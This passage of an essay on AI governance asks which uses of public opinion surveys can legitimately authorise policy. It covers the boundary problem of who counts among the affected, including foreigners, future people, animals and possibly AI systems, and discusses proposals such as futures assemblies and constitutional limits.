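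In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight sceptical arguments are plausible at first but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but warn against dismissing it too early. Himmelreich also wants AI governance to be more democratic, and mainly disputes the method. Steingrüber and Baum lean towards a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopolies over AI.

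### Uses of surveys, from weakest to strongest

The evidence and procedure a survey needs depend on how it is used, because permission to investigate a problem is easier to justify than permission to coerce people.

1. Putting an issue on the agenda. A survey needs to show only that many people are concerned. It doesn't need a majority or a ranking, because officials who look into the issue remain free to do nothing. The polls on the speed of AI development easily meet this standard.
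2. Supplying values for expert analysis. The sample should represent the population, and the question should separate people's values from their factual beliefs. Experts should publish the answers they filter out. The experiments on happiness and suffering aren't representative enough yet.
3. Breaking a tie. Officials must have independent grounds for thinking that two options are about equally good, and the survey must have compared those two options directly. A general preference for safety wouldn't help them choose between two kinds of safety inspection.
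4. Ruling an option out. This takes more than breaking a tie, because the option might have been the best one. Opposition should be large, should persist when pollsters change the wording and the alternatives, and should survive exposure to the arguments. The option's supporters should be able to reopen the question, and no majority should be able to rule out respect for basic rights. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a large majority of voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, which is a good start towards meeting this requirement but comes from a single poll.
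5. Authorising coercive measures. An enforced pause would let officials fine companies, close laboratories and stop the production of chips. This requires a lawful procedure in which citizens have an equal opportunity to take part, opponents can campaign, and everyone knows beforehand what the result will do. Citizens must also be able to remove those who use the power, or reverse the decision. A legislature can meet these conditions when polls are against it, and a referendum can meet them where the law provides for one. An opinion poll can't, even if 90% of respondents say yes.

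## People whom no survey can ask

A referendum can authorise a government to act for the people who had the right to vote in it. An American law on advanced AI would also affect foreigners, people born after the vote, animals, and possibly AI systems. Even among people who would live under the law, national polls of voters exclude immigrants without citizenship, and national polls of adults exclude children, who will probably live with the results longest.

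### The boundary problem

Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who should take part in which decision. A democracy cannot settle this question by voting alone, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote, and a vote on that would need its own electorate, and so on without end. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people".

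In 2014, 55% of voters in Scotland rejected independence from the United Kingdom. People living in England, including those born in Scotland, had no vote, although independence would have changed their country too. A different electorate might have voted differently, and the referendum could not show which electorate was the right one.

The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory has no principled way to decide who belongs in the electorate. The philosopher Robert Goodin finds this unsatisfactory, because it would cast doubt on everything an electorate decides. In his paper in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), he explains that basing electorates on geography once made sense because people dealt mostly with their neighbours. Including everyone nearby roughly included everyone with a stake. People's actions now have large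 effects far away, so Goodin thinks the same reason supports extending votes across borders.

### Two principles applied to one decision

Two principles dominate the debate over who should have a say in a decision. According to the all-affected principle, it should be everyone whose relevant interests the decision affects, and nobody else. According to the all-subjected principle, it should be those whom the decision binds, as a law binds those who must obey it.

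Suppose Congress votes on a law that would stop companies from training more powerful AI models for three years.

| | Affected? | Subject to the law? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer at an American AI company | Yes | Yes |
| An immigrant in Texas without citizenship | Yes | Yes |
| A Taiwanese chip maker that must follow American export rules | Yes | Yes, if the law extends those rules |
| A patient in Kenya waiting for a drug that AI might help to discover | Yes | No |
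| A child born in 2060 | Probably | Only if the law is still in force |

Suppose Congress votes to speed up AI development by removing regulations. This would place almost nobody under a new legal duty, but if it led to a catastrophe, people everywhere could die. The all-subjected principle would give most foreigners no say in a decision that might kill them.

The all-affected principle has the opposite problem of including too many people. Goodin pointed out in 2007 that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know the decision, which itself depends on who takes part. To avoid this circularity, he would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean everyone in the world. Dahl had noticed the difficulty in 1970, though he called the principle very likely the best available. A Latin American friend had suggested to him, half seriously, that people in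 the friend's country should vote in American elections.

Critics deny that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a right to a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them, but none is entitled to a vote on it. Defenders can reply that only some interests count, and that staying alive is more plausibly one of them than the hope of marrying a particular person. A say can also take forms other than a vote. Gustaf Arrhenius, who led the project behind Bowman's collection, mentions vetoes and rights to make proposals or join the discussion. The Kenyan patient might have a claim to a hearing in Congress, perhaps through her government, without having a claim to a vote.

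### What people in other countries think

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. In the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, roughly half were more concerned than excited. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country.

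Two surveys published in September 2026 also found mixed attitudes toward AI. Gallup found that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew found pessimism about jobs and inequality in a survey that also covered 37 countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). These results are compatible, since someone can feel hopeful about AI and still expect it to put people out of work.

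People in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons, as Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*. In a sample of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population, about 350 would come from China and India and about 40 from the United States. The finding that 64% of Americans say AI is moving too fast is therefore weak evidence of what people worldwide think.

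Support for some kind of oversight is more widespread. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a 15-country survey in which slightly more than one in three people counted the development of AI among their main worries for the next five years. But wanting a regulator at home doesn't imply wanting the United States to impose a pause. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that people were more likely to trust their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than to trust the United States or China.

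### Could a world poll give a mandate?

A campaigner could respond by polling the whole world, but would first have to choose how to weight the answers. The medians in the 25-country survey give Greece as much weight as Brazil, which has about 20 times as many people. Counting each person equally would give China and India great influence, and people in China may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

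The Global South is also "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI, according to Dreksler, Law and colleagues, and online projects such as the Global Dialogues mostly reach young people. Better sampling could fix these gaps, but without a world legislature, a global majority would still have nobody to authorise.

Americans can at least ask their own government to cooperate with others. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2023, after reading arguments for both, 41% of US voters preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation. That result could support negotiating a treaty, but other countries would still have to agree to it.

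### Future people who will exist in any case

Foreigners can state their preferences if asked, but future people can't. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats the inclusion of future people as a separate boundary problem, because they can't take part and would need proxies.

The simplest case is a child who will be born next month whatever Congress decides. She has no opinion on AI, but others can safely assume that she will want to stay alive, be healthy and have some control over her life. The main danger is that politicians will neglect her. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill trace this neglect to ignorance about the future, to impatience and partiality, and to institutions that reward quick results. They say most elected officials plan only two to five years ahead.

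Young adults could speak for her, since they will share more of her future than older adults will. But American polls disagree about whether young people worry more about AI, and Poushter and colleagues found that in most countries people aged 50 or over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about it.

However, few future people are certain to exist. Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive, and a major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us would still have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars. If AI changes life as much as those inventions did, speeding up or slowing down its development will eventually mean that entirely different people are born.

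If two policies would lead to the same number of people, a government can compare how well the people of 2080 would live under each, whoever they turn out to be, and prefer the policy under which people would live better. This comparison doesn't help when one policy would lead to a much larger population, or to extinction.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

In his paper in Bowman's collection, Arrhenius imagines that every possible future person has a guardian angel who votes for whatever is best for that person. Each vote is weighted by how much the person stands to gain or lose. This is an ideal, not a practical proposal, but it shows what perfect representation would require.

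The guardians first need to know whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Suppose Congress must choose between developing AI quickly and slowly, with the following results.

| Group | Number of people | What is at stake for each | Weighted votes if existence can be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 5 units better off if AI is slow | 40 billion for slow |
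| People who will exist only if AI is slow | 1 billion | A life worth 50 units | 50 billion for slow |
| People who will exist only if AI is fast | 100 billion | A life worth 1 unit | 100 billion for fast |

Fast development wins by 100 billion to 90 billion, although everybody alive would be worse off. Arrhenius shows that the option with the greatest total welfare always wins under this voting system, just as it would under totalism. The system therefore leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion about huge populations with lives barely worth living. Arrhenius says one could see this as a reason to reject the system or as a new argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

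If existence can't be better or worse than non-existence, the last two groups have nothing at stake. Their guardians abstain, and slow development wins by 40 billion to nothing. The same assumption has a disturbing consequence, though this result may seem more democratic. Suppose the 100 billion people would be miserable, and everyone alive today would gain 5 units from fast development. The guardians of the miserable people would still abstain, so the living could bring them into existence for their own benefit.

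Under a third rule, guardians would vote against a miserable life but abstain on a happy one. This would suit people who want to prevent vast suffering but see no value in creating happy people. Each of the three rules assumes a view about population ethics, so none is neutral. The experiments on creating happy and unhappy people can't be used to choose between the rules on behalf of future people, because only people alive today took part.

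Whether AI develops quickly or slowly, the people who then exist may be glad of the pace, but they would be different people in each case. No fixed group could therefore authorise the choice, and later approval wouldn't show that the government had chosen correctly.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007), the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö examines where a model of democracy as adding up interests has to give way to an epistemic model, in which the purpose of democratic procedures is to reach good decisions. On an epistemic model, nobody has to guess how possible people would vote. But good decisions about future people still require a view about which futures are better, and the public disagrees about that.

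### Animals and AI systems

Animals can suffer but can't understand a ballot. Some AI systems can discuss policy fluently, but nobody knows whether they can suffer.

In another paper in Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that being affected by a decision, or subject to it, isn't enough to qualify for the electorate. A member must also be a patient, meaning a being with sentience or consciousness, and an agent, which might mean being able to obey laws or recognise authority. They don't think being human is itself required, but they doubt AI systems will ever meet both conditions. Sentient animals that can't be agents in this sense might still have a claim to protection, and people could speak for them.

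Giving AI systems votes would raise a further problem even if the systems were conscious, because a company could make a million copies of one before an election. A decision on the speed of AI development would also affect how many such systems exist. If they can suffer, they may be most of the victims in the futures Vinding wants to prevent. A survey of humans can measure only whether humans care about them.

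### Representatives for the future

John and MacAskill propose several ways to represent future generations. The most modest are research institutes inside government and "posterity impact statements", in which legislators would have to publish the long-term effects of their bills. Both provide information without giving anyone new power over the public.

John and MacAskill also propose permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens chosen by lot. Members would serve for about two years on high salaries, set their own agenda and advise the government on behalf of future people. John and MacAskill think the assemblies' advice would have nearly as much authority as a consensus statement from the general population. Lafont's objection to citizens' assemblies applies here too, since the rest of the public would not have taken part. And an assembly that resembles today's population would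 not be representative of the future people it is meant to speak for.

Their most radical proposal is a second legislative chamber for future generations, with the power to block laws. To encourage its members to look ahead, their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. In one version, the chamber's future members would set those pensions. This could discourage short-sighted decisions, but the judges would all belong to the future that those decisions had produced. People who would have lived under a different policy couldn't object, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to withhold the pensions.

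Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. Citing these examples, John and MacAskill suggest that offices with a veto or similar power are too partisan to survive a change of government, so they recommend starting with advisory bodies.

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed another approach, called Future Design, in which people alive today speak as members of a future generation. In an experiment that Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues published in 2017, groups of three chose between a larger and a smaller payment, and taking the larger one left less money for the next group. The smaller, sustainable option was chosen by 28% of groups when no member spoke for later groups, and by 60% when one member had that role.

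Officials in the Japanese town of Yahaba tried a similar method in 2015. Some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves and others as residents of 2060, and the groups then agreed on joint priorities. Keishiro Hara, Saijo and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than half of the chosen measures had come from the 2060 groups.

These results suggest that a simple change of role can make people more generous to their successors, though participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped for a generous choice. The results don't show that people can work out what their successors would want when it is less obvious than in the laboratory, where the next group existed and wanted money. Someone who imagines living in 2060 has also already assumed that she will exist then, so the method can't help her judge whether a larger or smaller population would be better.

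### Rights that no majority may override

A constitution could limit what insiders may do to outsiders instead of giving outsiders a say. In *Defining the demos* (2012), the philosopher Ben Saunders argues that only agents can have a vote, and that for everyone else we should ask what a democratic group may do. Such limits can protect outsiders better than a vote would. If a town wants to dump poison in a river, a right to clean water may protect the family downstream when one extra vote would not.

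Courts have begun to protect people's future interests. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled part of the country's climate law unconstitutional. The law left so much of the emissions cutting until after 2030 that it threatened the future freedom of the young people who had brought the case. The court also considered complaints from claimants living in Bangladesh and Nepal but found no violation of their rights.

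A similar rule for AI might forbid a government to permit any project whose risk of mass death exceeds a stated limit. It would protect foreigners and children without asking their opinion, though somebody would have to estimate the risk. Rights work less well for people whose existence depends on the policy. Someone with a decent life can't say that a policy made her worse off if she would never have existed without it. A being whose life contains nothing but misery has a better complaint, so a constitution could forbid creating such lives. This ban might achieve part of what Vinding wants, but its authority would come from the victims' rights rather than from what most people prefer.

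In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to judges having the final say on rights. He argued that people disagree about rights as much as about policy, and that judges also settle their disagreements by voting. A constitutional limit on AI would therefore replace the judgement of many voters with that of a few judges. That is easier to defend for a right almost everybody accepts, such as the right not to be killed, than for a disputed claim about population ethics.

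### Present citizens and self-appointed guardians

The opposing view is that present citizens may decide by their own values. Many of them care about their grandchildren, foreigners and animals, and can vote accordingly. If they do, giving those interests separate representation would count them twice. Citizens of a country also share institutions, taxes and obligations that they don't share with the rest of the world. In Bowman's collection, the political theorist David Miller criticises both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles, and argues that equality and solidarity among citizens should guide where boundaries go.

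One reason to distrust this argument is that James Mill used a similar one in 1820, when he wrote that women didn't need the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. Women who disagreed could say so, and eventually won the vote, but future people can't correct anyone who misjudges their interests.

The unborn can't correct their official representatives. *Democracy and Its Critics* (Dahl, 1989) describes rule by guardians who claim superior knowledge as the perennial alternative to democracy. A guardian of the unborn would be especially hard to hold to account, because the people she represents could never dismiss her. Nor could she prove that they agreed with her, whether she demanded a pause in AI development so that future people get to exist at all or opposed one because delay would prevent billions of happy lives.

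This danger is smaller when the representatives can only publish information or give advice, because voters can still reject it. It hardly arises with citizens of other countries, who can speak for themselves. The United States could consult them before it acted, or negotiate limits on AI with their governments, although some of those governments have no democratic mandate.
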